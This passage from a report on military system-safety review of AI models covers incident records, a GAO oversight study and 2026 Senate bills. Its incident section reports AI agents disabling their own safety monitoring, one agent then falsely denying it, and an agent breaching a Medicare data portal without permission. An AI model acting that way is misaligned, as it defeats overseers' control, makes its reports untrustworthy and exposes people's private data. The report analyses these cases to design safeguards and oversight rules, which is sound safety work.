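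over one system's life. The mishap is Remote whatever the model does, provided that the safeguards are independent. An official could accept that risk once for any version of the model, as long as each update left the safeguards alone and added no new functions.

### Incident records and the hazard log

The department expects analysts looking for hazards to use mishap data and lessons from similar systems, among other inputs. For language models, the most relevant records now come from the developers. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

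ABC News (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. An analyst can open an entry without one. If the fires model became an agent with access to its own software, it might switch off the age check to finish a task. The entry would list that tendency as a causal factor, and the obvious mitigation would be to keep the check on a machine that the agent can't reach. Because of the false denial, testers should use system logs rather than the agent's account to confirm whether the check is on.

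In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Under the military standard, the breach might not count as a mishap, since it may have involved no injury or damage. It still belongs in the log of any military agent with network access, as evidence that such an agent may enter systems it has no permission to use.

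A supplier's delay in reporting a breach matters as much as the breach itself. If a supplier took three months to report that the fires model was answering "clear" without data, the fleet would give about 75 false clearances in the meantime, and officers would miss seven or eight of them.

The 19 published cases aren't enough to assign a probability level, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tasks the agents performed in total or how many similar cases went unnoticed. The program can count both errors and tasks from its own records, but the resulting rate will be too low if the records include only the errors that officers catch.

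### The GAO study of October 2026

All of this takes staff and clear responsibilities. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined both in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study dated 14 October 2026. The study covers Responsible AI, the department's approach to safe and trustworthy AI, which is broader and vaguer than system safety. According to the study, the department reported 378 uses of AI as of February. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer provides central guidance, and the military services and defense agencies carry it out under a plan with 64 lines of effort.

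GAO found problems with collaboration and staffing. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February. GAO recommended that the chief AI officer address the workforce needs and settle the roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule of the forum that is supposed to resolve Responsible AI issues. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations.

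GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each, including projects on automatic target recognition and AI agents. Four respondents said that no requirements for their project matched the Responsible AI tenets, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Officials also admitted that projects don't always adhere closely to the guidelines, according to Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

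Ten selected projects can't represent all 378, and a project without Responsible AI requirements may still have a good hazard log. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because without monitoring a program can't confirm that retraining worked, notice that an update has made the behavior more frequent, or learn that a risk acceptance should lapse. The department may not be learning much from its purchases either. In a separate study of how agencies buy AI, officials from the Defense Department and three other agencies told GAO that their policies didn't require them to collect lessons learned.

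### Proposals before Congress

Several Senate proposals from 2026 would write parts of this process into law, where the Pentagon's waiver board could not remove them. None appears to have passed yet.

Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), comes closest to requiring the standard itself. It covers AI that recommends targets or courses of action, and would require such systems to follow the military standards on system safety. They would also have to give operators timely feedback on the "quality and sufficiency" of their data, which is almost exactly what the fires model fails to do. Systems whose algorithms had materially changed would need a new review and risk assessment. But the bill exempts most semi-autonomous weapon systems from advance review, so an update to the fires model would probably be exempt from that last requirement.

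The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, is less strict about updates. A verification would last three years and also cover any "substantially similar" variant. At one release every two months, 18 versions of a model could enter service in that time. Later changes would still need testing to ensure that critical safety features had not degraded, but a change in what the model tends to do might not count as the degradation of a feature. The bill's two risk grades for AI capabilities also depend on private data and mission failure and don't mention deaths, while the military standard's severity categories include deaths but not private data or mission failure.

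Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would let nobody below an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approve AI that supports lethal targeting. The program would first have to document the system's known limitations, failure modes and assumptions. The fires officer's system would need this approval however low its risk code. This would ensure that senior officials review it, but might produce a long queue of systems awaiting approval.

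Senator Mark Kelly's bill is the most detailed on incidents. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026) would create a central repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses, modeled on aviation safety reporting, and let operators report concerns without fear of reprisal. The 270 false clearances that officers catch each year would all belong in this repository. The Senate Armed Services Committee included a similar repository in its draft of the 2027 defense bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that AI systems work under realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

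*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal by Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks that would also require reports from companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to report worrying model behavior within seven days of discovering that it was material, and certify at least every 90 days that the information they had given the Pentagon was still accurate. Gillibrand's own bill has the same seven-day limit and lists deceptive behavior and unauthorized autonomous action among the things to report. Under such a rule, a program office might hear of something like the Medicare breach within about a week of its discovery, soon enough to check whether its own agents had the same tendency.
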